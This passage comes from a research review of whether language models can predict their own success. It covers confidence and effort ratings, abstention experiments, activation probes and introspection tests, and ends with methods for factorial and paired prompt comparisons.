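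They then checked whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, only slightly better than chance, which they describe as a lack of introspection. That conclusion goes too far, because the prompt asked about difficulty for students and revealed the answer. Even ratings that perfectly matched the difficulty for students would have predicted the model's mistakes poorly wherever those mistakes differed from the students'.

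The form of the question can matter more than the choice of model. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models what percentage of students in the relevant grade would correctly answer each of 631 multiple-choice questions from the US national mathematics assessment for grades 4, 8 and 12. The models' estimates had correlations of −0.14 to 0.14 with the real percentages. GPT-4o did hardly better, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.15, but its ratings of SAT mathematics had a correlation of 0.55 in Li and colleagues' study. Both the tests and the prompts differed, so a near-zero result with one prompt does not show that a model has no information about students' difficulties.

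Acquaye and colleagues got much better predictions when they had a model answer each question 300 times, playing students at four skill levels, and counted the right answers. For the models in their main comparison, the correlations with real results ranged from about 0.4 to 0.78. Combining three Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades, although the researchers chose these models for their good results on the same questions.

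They suggest that models that are weaker at mathematics simulate students better, but the evidence is mixed. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-27B answer almost the same share of the questions correctly (81% and 83%), yet their correlations for grade 8 were 0.44 and 0.72. Gemma-3-27B also did better at that grade than the weaker Gemma-2-9B. The model family seems to matter at least as much as mathematical ability. The simulated students often chose different wrong answers from real ones, so the method is better at predicting how many students will fail a question than which wrong answers they will choose.

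These results are a reason for caution about time horizons that rely on a model's estimates of how long humans take to solve problems, although solving time and the share of wrong answers are different measures.

### Predictions before an attempt

A user or a program can use a model's advance confidence to decide whether to let it attempt a task, which is useful when failure would have serious consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this confidence on the 1,140 Python programming tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told the model not to solve the task, asked for its percentage chance of succeeding in a single attempt, and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They then gave the model the task separately and ran its program.

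All the Llama, GPT and Claude models predicted more successes than they achieved, despite the warning. Most still gave higher ratings to the tasks they could solve than to those they could not. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no less overconfident and no better at telling the two kinds of task apart, as measured by AUROC. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC seemed to improve, although most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

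Barkan and colleagues had to switch reasoning off in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 because a model could otherwise write and review the whole program in its hidden reasoning before stating a percentage. The percentage would come before the visible answer but after the attempt, so it would be confidence in a completed attempt rather than a prediction. Any study that asks a reasoning model for a prediction on a short problem faces this difficulty, including Yang and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-20b. Switching reasoning off solves it, but the results then describe these models without the reasoning they normally use on hard tasks.

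### Contracts with feedback

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make better predictions after seeing how their earlier ones turned out. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. All earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt.

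The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were worth accepting. A model that accepted or declined every contract would make an average profit of zero, while one that predicted perfectly would average $0.50 per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but every model remained somewhat overconfident. AUROC improved only slightly in the models whose profits rose most, and not at all in Sonnet 3.5.

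Profits can rise without better discrimination because a decision depends on a cutoff as well as on the ratings. Suppose a model uses only two ratings, 90% and 80%. It gives 90% to six in ten solvable tasks and to three in ten unsolvable ones, and 80% to all the rest. The AUROC is 0.65. If the model accepts any contract rated above 50%, it accepts them all and makes nothing. If it accepts only those rated 90%, its average profit per contract is

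0.5 × 0.6 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × $1 = $0.15.

Its ratings are exactly the same as before, and so is the AUROC. It has only become more selective.

The models may not have learned even this from experience alone. The prompt described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, and advised them to be "more judicious in the future". A model that declined more contracts after a failure was following that advice. The models also received no feedback on whether they would have succeeded at the contracts they declined.

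The choice of tasks creates another limitation. For each task, either all the models had succeeded or all had failed, so its population difficulty was 0 or 1. The researchers replaced some tasks for the two newest models to keep the outcomes known. A model could therefore do well by recognizing tasks that are hard for models in general, even if it had no information about its own strengths. To distinguish these two abilities, the contracts would need to include tasks that some models solve and others fail.

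Barkan and colleagues found that each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above some level and declined them when it was below. They conclude that the models acted approximately rationally on ratings that were too high. Models often declined contracts they had rated well above 50%, which the researchers explain as risk aversion. Another explanation is that the stated percentages were inflated and the models partly corrected for this when deciding. Ghosh and colleagues' small Qwen models likewise passed on many answers they had rated at 90 or more. The contract experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because the model wrote its percentage just before its decision, it may also have chosen the decision to fit the number.

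### Predictions during a long task

On longer tasks, reasoning can stay enabled, because a model cannot finish the work before it makes its first prediction. Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project by running commands and editing files. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting its work it gave a final estimate. They told the models in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

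The ratings mostly did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All ten models and settings were overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The final rating had a significantly higher AUROC than the first in four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

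The Sonnet models showed a distinctive rise and fall in AUROC. It rose at first because they quickly grew confident on the tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly but kept rising, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. For several of these models, it recovered when the prompt asked them to reflect on the finished work. A steady rise in confidence during a long task is therefore weak evidence that the task is going well.

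The reasoning models were no better than the others at any of this, and sometimes worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected training in reasoning to help models notice and correct their mistakes. They also cite two earlier studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which many models were more overconfident after answering a question than before.

### Effort and ability

Asking about something other than confidence might produce more useful ratings. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from psychological research on how people appraise situations. The study gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight fields, including coding, mathematics and emotional understanding. A standard group of tasks came from the older collection BIG-Bench, and a hard group included questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After answering, the model rated its effort,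 understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with how pleasant the task was and how it affected the model's goals and self-esteem. It always rated its confidence last. Most of the study's ratings, including those of effort, were therefore made after the attempt and are not forecasts.

High effort ratings predicted wrong answers and high ability ratings predicted right ones, usually better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best single rating had an AUROC about 10 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8 points higher for open ones. The ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem were of little use. Choosing the best of several ratings for each model somewhat overstates the advantage, because some ratings will score higher by chance.

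A bigger problem is that these scores mix tasks of very different difficulty. The models got almost no pronunciations of Japanese characters right but answered most questions about cause and effect correctly. A rating that only distinguished these two kinds of task would have a high AUROC, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the tasks into 17 overlapping groups by the kind of thinking they require, effort had an average AUROC of 0.68 and confidence 0.66. The table shows some of these groups.

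| Kind of task | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 |
| Quick, intuitive judgment | 0.697 | 0.665 |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.665 | 0.723 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 |

Effort ratings are a poor guide to success on factual questions, probably because recalling a wrong fact takes no more effort than recalling a right one. They are more useful for calculations with many steps, where more effort also means more chances to go wrong. Another advantage of effort ratings is that they used the whole scale instead of bunching near the top.

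Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence. This result is weaker than it seems because an effort rating is not a probability. The researchers reversed the effort scale and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so an effort of 7 out of 10 became a 33% chance of success, although no model stated that probability. On hard tasks, where the models are often wrong, a conversion that produces low numbers will look well calibrated almost automatically.

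Effort ratings seem to reflect mainly how hard a task is for models in general. The 12 models agreed closely on which standard tasks took the most effort (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on which deserved the most confidence (0.57). The researchers also measured how much each rating improved a statistical prediction of which answers were right. When they controlled for prompt length on the standard tasks, effort ratings increased pseudo-*R*², a measure of fit, by 0.097 and confidence ratings increased it by 0.061. When they instead controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside language model, the increases were 0.008 for effort and 0.010 for confidence.

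Once an evaluator has an outside estimate of difficulty, effort ratings predict success no better than confidence ratings. The small remaining improvement could come from information that only the model has about itself, or from errors in the outside ratings. One sign that effort ratings depend on the model as well as the task is that larger models gave lower effort ratings for the same tasks. But they might also do so because their training text describes such tasks as easy for capable systems.

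### Reflecting before answering or passing

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran one experiment in which models gave ratings before answering. They gave six models the hard tasks and let them reply "ABSTAIN" instead of answering. In some versions of the prompt, the model first had to rate its confidence, the effort it would need, its ability, or all three. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on the questions it chose to answer.

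| Model | Must answer | May pass, no rating | Confidence first | Effort first | All three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
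| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

For GPT-5.2 mini, nearly all of the improvement came from being allowed to pass, and the ratings added about one point. Claude and DeepSeek gained more from reflecting. But accuracy on the answered questions can rise either because a model identifies the particular questions it would get wrong or because it passes on a whole category that is hard for it.

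Claude's results on the 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam are an example of the second. When Claude was allowed to pass, it passed on fewer than 1% of the questions if it gave no rating and on 67% if it rated effort first. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 3.1%, compared with 4.1% when it had to answer everything. It got about five right, and would have got about seven right if it had passed at random, so it recognized that the set was hard but showed no sign of knowing which questions it could solve. Its overall accuracy still rose because it skipped so many questions that it would almost certainly have got wrong.

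On a set of 500 factual questions, Claude did choose well which questions to answer. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% when it had to answer to 43.8% when it could pass, and to 50.3% when it also rated effort first. This fits the finding that models judge their recall of facts more accurately than their reasoning.

The researchers also scored the decisions to pass with F1, which combines the share of passed questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of questions it would have got wrong that it passed on. Claude's F1 was 0.32 without a rating and 0.59 with the effort rating. But a model with Claude's accuracy that passed on every question would score 0.84, so on tasks this hard, a higher F1 may only mean that the model passed more often.

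A better comparison ranks the questions by the rating given before answering and measures accuracy as the evaluator includes more of them, starting with the most promising. By this measure, confidence did better than effort in four of the six models, and effort did better in Gemini and Llama. Effort's advantage in ratings given after the answer does not clearly extend to predictions. The average of the three ratings did best in four models, possibly because an average has fewer ties and less noise than a single rating from 1 to 10.

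Gemini's ratings ranked the questions by difficulty fairly well, but outside a small set of moral questions it almost never passed on a question, even when it had just rated its own effort or ability. An evaluator who looked only at its decisions to answer or pass would have concluded that it could not tell hard questions from easy ones. The ratings also have a weakness, because the prompt asked for the rating and the answer in a single reply. A reasoning model such as Qwen3-30B can therefore work out its answer before it writes the rating. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off to prevent this.

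## Whether self-ratings reflect self-knowledge

A model's confidence can predict its success for two reasons. The model may detect something about its own state, such as the lack of a stored answer. Or it may recognize that the question resembles ones that are usually hard, in which case anyone familiar with such questions could have given the same rating.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call these model-side and question-side information in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. Xia and colleagues' simulation showed that question-side information alone can produce a high AUROC and a low ECE. This information can be as simple as the question's subject, if a model is strong in science and weak in history. It can also be the question's form, since a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one. Ratings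 that only distinguish the two forms will therefore look informative.

Good scores therefore fit either explanation. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether models can monitor their own thinking.

### Five tests

| Test | Result that favors self-knowledge | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
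| Another model makes the same predictions | The model predicts itself better than the other model does | The other model may be weaker or simply very different |
| A simple program predicts success from the question's wording | The model's ratings or activations predict much better | The program may miss signs of difficulty that any language model would notice |
| The evaluator controls for an outside difficulty rating | The model's ratings still add information | Errors in the outside rating leave some difficulty uncontrolled |
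| A probe reads the activations before the answer | The activations predict success | Activations also represent the question, and the model may not use what the probe reads |
| The evaluator changes the model | Its self-ratings change to match | The model may only register that something is unusual |

If a second model predicts a model's mistakes as well as that model's own ratings do, self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the ratings, though the model may still have some. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, effort ratings added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for an outside difficulty rating.

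An evaluator can avoid rating difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that run the same layers repeatedly. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of which questions the model would get right, once those predictions accounted for difficulty. The activations still distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question, but an outside model reading the unfinished reasoning might have done so too.

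### Difficulty for people and for the model

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used E2H-AMC, the competition problems that Bao and colleagues also used. One probe predicted each problem's human difficulty score, which was based on the results of large numbers of secondary-school students. Another predicted the model's own success rate, which they estimated from 50 attempts per problem for two Qwen models and five for gpt-oss-20b.

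Each probe was a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers fitted it on 640 problems, chose the layer and token position with another 160, and tested it on 2,975. For comparison, they fitted a predictor that used only the words in the problem and gave rarer words more weight. The table shows rank correlations with the true values.

| Model | Student difficulty, probe | Student difficulty, words only | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, words only |
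|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The activations predicted both difficulty for students and the model's own success rate better than the words did, but they matched difficulty for students much more closely. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models represent the two separately, and that more reasoning makes a model's own chance of success harder to predict.

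Noise in the success rates probably explains part of this contrast. A problem that gpt-oss-20b solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being solved in all five attempts, which would make it indistinguishable from a problem the model always solves. Such cases become more common as the model improves, which limits the correlation any probe could reach at high effort. Noise is a weaker explanation for the Qwen models, where the gap was still more than 0.2 with 50 attempts per problem.

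The researchers also used probes to predict whether a majority vote over five attempts would be right. gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC is averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. At high effort the model got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A small neural network used as a probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so at least some of the information was still present in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

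A probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's own results predicted its failures better than the student scores did at every level of effort, which is stronger evidence that the two kinds of difficulty differ. As effort rose, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the student scores also fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the model wrote more on problems that students find hard, and they interpret the length of its reasoning as a sign of human difficulty rather than of its own risk of failure. But longer reasoning also went with lower success, as one would expect if length tracked the model's own difficulty.

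These probes are useful wherever their information comes from. The researchers used them to send each MATH problem to a model that was likely to solve it at low cost, and matched the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort while cutting costs by about 70%. Testing for self-knowledge, however, would also require a comparison with another language model. Counting words is a weak substitute for reading the problem, and a second model's activations might have predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures just as well.

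### Predictions by another model

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations for the same question. With Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage on complete test sets.

Gemma and Llama were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that detected whether Gemma would succeed was therefore usually right about Llama too. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, probes of a model's own activations predicted its success better than probes of the other model's activations on all three factual datasets,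 but not on either mathematics dataset.

The reported factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own activations closed. With a fourth, larger model added to the comparison, the gain on TriviaQA was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The selection of questions also handicaps the outside probe, because any sign of the other model's success points to the wrong answer. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so it does not automatically create one. The difference between subjects makes sense if a model's memory for a particular fact depends on its training, while any model can detect the structure of a mathematics problem from its text.

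Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared whole models instead of probes. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are poor evidence for or against self-knowledge, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate.

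They also found that an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from the past results of eight models predicted success better than separate models that each learned from one, by an average of 2.2 points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC. Much of what predicts a model's mistakes is evidently common to many models, and a predictor can learn it from past results without introspection.

### Predicting behavior

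Models may be better at predicting what they will write than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their replies to hypothetical prompts without reasoning in writing first. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its reply, or whether the reply would be an even number. Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on other kinds of prompt.

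They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%, which did not close the gap.

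Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behavior to test whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it further on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why it failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, since it could hardly compose the story before writing its first token.

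Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models can differ in ways that make each one's own behavior easier for it to learn. Testing each pair in both directions does not rule this out, although it does rule out one model simply being better at the task. Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. They checked how well each model's answers to questions about grammar and word choice matched the probabilities that it, or another model, assigned to the text. Similar models predicted each other better, but models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. However, Song and colleagues did not fine-tune the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before such training, so the two results are compatible.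 *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports, by contrast, that frontier models have privileged access to their own behavior without explicit training for it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone cannot reproduce, and a second-order representation, meaning that the model represents its own state as such. Self-simulation meets only the first condition, because a model can run its usual computation and read off the result without representing that it is doing so. The first condition is enough for an evaluator who wants ratings that add information, while the second matters for the stronger claim that a model inspects its own states.

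Researchers can also add a vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether they have been altered. Singh and colleagues added a control in which only the prompt pushed the model toward an unusual state. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these cases too, even when explicitly told to distinguish it from the effects of the prompt. Their reports seem to track whether their state is unusual rather than whether someone has altered their activations.

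Even accurate self-simulation would not be enough for a good confidence rating. A model that predicts it will answer 9 to the palindrome problem still has to work out that 9 is wrong. Binder and colleagues tested predictions of whether a model would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a question closer to reliability. They found no advantage for self-prediction. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

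### Decisions instead of ratings

A model's self-ratings may simply imitate the many expressions of confidence and doubt in its training text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested decisions instead of ratings, as psychologists do with animals. In his Delegate Game, the model first saw how a teammate had done on 50 questions. It could then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. If the model has access to its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test.

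It might also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman controlled for this with partial correlations. If *x* is success in the earlier test, *y* is the decision to answer and *z* is a sign of difficulty,

partial correlation = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) ÷ √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

If success and the decision to answer correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.5 with how easy the question looks, then the partial correlation controlling for apparent ease is (0.4 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.2, half the original correlation. Ackerman controlled for several signs of difficulty at once, including subject, question length and, for GPQA, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

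Many models still showed a significant relation, and newer models generally did better, but the highest partial correlation with success was 0.3. The correlations were stronger, reaching nearly 0.5, when Ackerman replaced success with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. A model can score well on this measure by acting on its uncertainty, even when that uncertainty poorly predicts whether its answer is correct.

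Signs of difficulty often influenced decisions at least as much, and sometimes misled the models. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever delegated well enough for the team to outscore both the model and its teammate, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their stated confidence followed the signs of difficulty more closely than their decisions did, and followed the entropy less closely. A model may therefore have some access to its own uncertainty that its ratings largely don't reflect.

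One objection is that possible answers compete with the delegation token for probability, so a high-probability answer could make delegation less likely without any self-assessment. To address this, Ackerman tested a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and the effect shrank but generally remained. His list of controls is harder to defend, as he partly acknowledges, because the model's use of any sign of difficulty missing from the list would be counted as introspection. He also did not test whether another model could have predicted the same decisions.

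In a second experiment, the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. As a baseline, Ackerman measured how often the model changed its answer when told that its response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. He also checked whether random guessing, choosing implausible options or more erratic answering could explain the gains. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed gains on both multiple-choice sets that none of these explained.

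### How a model computes its stated confidence

Experiments on a model's internals can show what its stated confidence rating depends on. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The model might assess the answer only when it reaches the request, or it might do so as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result later.

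They first added a vector that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, there was no effect. They then copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell although the question and answer stayed the same. The model reads from left to right, so the later request for confidence could not have affected the original activations at the line break. The assessment must therefore have begun before the request.

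Kumaran and colleagues next blocked the model from using particular earlier tokens when it wrote the rating. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Most ratings stayed the same even when the line break was blocked, and the researchers describe retrieval as the main way the model produces ratings, but not the only one.

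The stored assessment also contained information beyond how probable the answer's tokens had been. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. However, the 38% figure comes from layer 40, which is later than the layers where the model seems to retrieve the assessment, so the model may not use all of that information in its rating.

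These experiments show that stated confidence depends on an internal signal, but not that the signal is about the model itself. Intervening where the model begins its answer did not change the rating, which Kumaran and colleagues take as a sign that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But a model could evaluate any answer this way. If a person had typed the same answer in the same place, Gemma would have computed the same activations, and another model could read the same text and judge the fit.

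### Why probes and ratings can disagree

A probe may detect information that does not affect the rating. For example, suppose a model's activations contain two unrelated numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The model succeeds whenever *h*₁ is positive, but training has led it to state a confidence of 80 + 5*h*₂. A probe that reads *h*₁ will predict success perfectly, while the stated rating will not predict it at all. Even if *h*₁ did influence the rating, most of the effect would be hidden if the model wrote 95 for almost everything.

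Researchers also train the probe on hundreds or thousands of cases labelled right or wrong, so it learns which patterns in the activations go with success. A model that has never received such feedback about its own answers may have these patterns without having learned to connect them to the words "90% confident".

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give an extreme example from a different task. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to its activations during one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. By the end of this training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%, so the model learned to report the information long after a probe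 could detect it.

The probe reached 37.2% accuracy, better than chance, on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network cannot answer questions, so the probe's success there is no evidence that a model uses the information the probe reads. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that probes could read confidence in Gemma at positions where changing the activations had no effect on the rating. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the output changes, as Brauer and colleagues did for calculations at filler tokens.

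A model's failure to report its own states correctly is also only weak evidence that it lacks access to them. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the fully trained OLMo model's accuracy on the same question fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

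## Separating prompt effects from ability

Suppose an evaluator adds worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step and a request for confidence to a bare prompt, and accuracy rises. The two scores do not show which addition helped, or whether one lowered accuracy but was outweighed by the others. To find out, the evaluator has to vary the additions separately.

### Eight prompts for the same problems

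The prompt can include worked examples or not, ask for steps or an immediate answer, and ask for confidence or not, which makes eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). In a factorial experiment, the evaluator runs all eight on the same problems with the same model and sampling settings, so 500 problems require 4,000 replies. The evaluator must also mark every reply by the same method, one that, unlike the GSM8K script, does not favor any of the prompts.

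The accuracies below are invented, and each is an average over the versions with and without a confidence request.

| | No examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 50% | 58% |
| Step by step | 70% | 70% |

The main effect of a part is its average effect over all settings of the other parts. Examples add 8 points in the first row and nothing in the second, so their main effect is 4 points. The step-by-step instruction adds 20 points without examples and 12 with them, so its main effect is 16 points. An interaction is the change in one part's effect when another part changes. Here the interaction is 0 − 8 = −8 points. Main effects can mislead when an interaction is this large, because examples don't add 4 points in either row.

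*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) calculates the interaction differently, by adding the separate effects to the baseline and subtracting this prediction from the actual result: 70 − (50 + 8 + 20) = −8. A negative value means that the combination does worse than predicted, but not that it does harm. The examples and the instruction may both work by getting the model to write out its steps, which it only needs to do once. An evaluator who compared only the 50% prompt with the combined prompt would see a 20-point gain and might credit the examples with part of it.

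Interactions between prompt changes can be large. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) applied pairs of small changes, such as typing errors and extra quotation marks, to MMLU questions. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and the loss depended on which change came first.

The three parts are not fully independent. Examples with full solutions contradict an instruction to answer at once, so the evaluator would have to cut them down to bare answers in prompts with that instruction. The model may also leave out its confidence rating if the examples lack one, or copy the number if they include one. Only four of the eight prompts produce ratings, so calibration and discrimination can be compared only across those four.

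Testing every combination of five prompt parts would take 32 prompts. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which tests five changes to the design and training of small models, runs a balanced selection of 16 combinations instead. Running fewer combinations causes aliasing, which means that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the evaluator above runs only four prompts, and asks for confidence only in the one with neither examples nor steps and the one with both. Even if the confidence request had no effect, it would appear to change accuracy by (50 + 70)/2 − (58 + 70)/2 = −4 points, entirely because of the interaction between examples and steps.

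The analysis has to account for the fact that replies to the same question are related. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) does this with a regression that gives each question its own baseline, estimates main effects and interactions, and groups replies by question when calculating margins of error.

### A paired comparison

For two prompts, a table of counts is enough to apply the same idea. Prompt A gets 380 of 500 problems right and prompt B gets 398.

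| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 358 | 22 | 380 |
| A wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 398 | 102 | 500 |

Score each problem +1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average is (40 − 22) ÷ 500, a gain of 3.6 points. Its standard error is

√(62/500 − 0.036²) ÷ √500 ≈ 0.0157,

where 62 is the number of problems on which the prompts differ. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.1 points, so the plausible gain is between 0.5 and 6.7 points.

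An evaluator who treats the scores as independent would instead calculate

√((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.796 × 0.204) ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0263,

which gives a margin of about 5.1 points. The range would then include zero, and the evaluator would conclude that B might be no better. This formula allows for the possibility that one prompt happened to get easier problems, which cannot happen when both get the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason, and Greenblatt's paired tests of filler text did the same for prompts.

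Some of the 62 differences would probably appear even if the evaluator ran prompt A twice, because the model's replies vary between runs. Averaging the scores of several replies to each problem reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a standard error of about 4 points with one reply per problem, and 1 to 2 points for a paired comparison with averaging.

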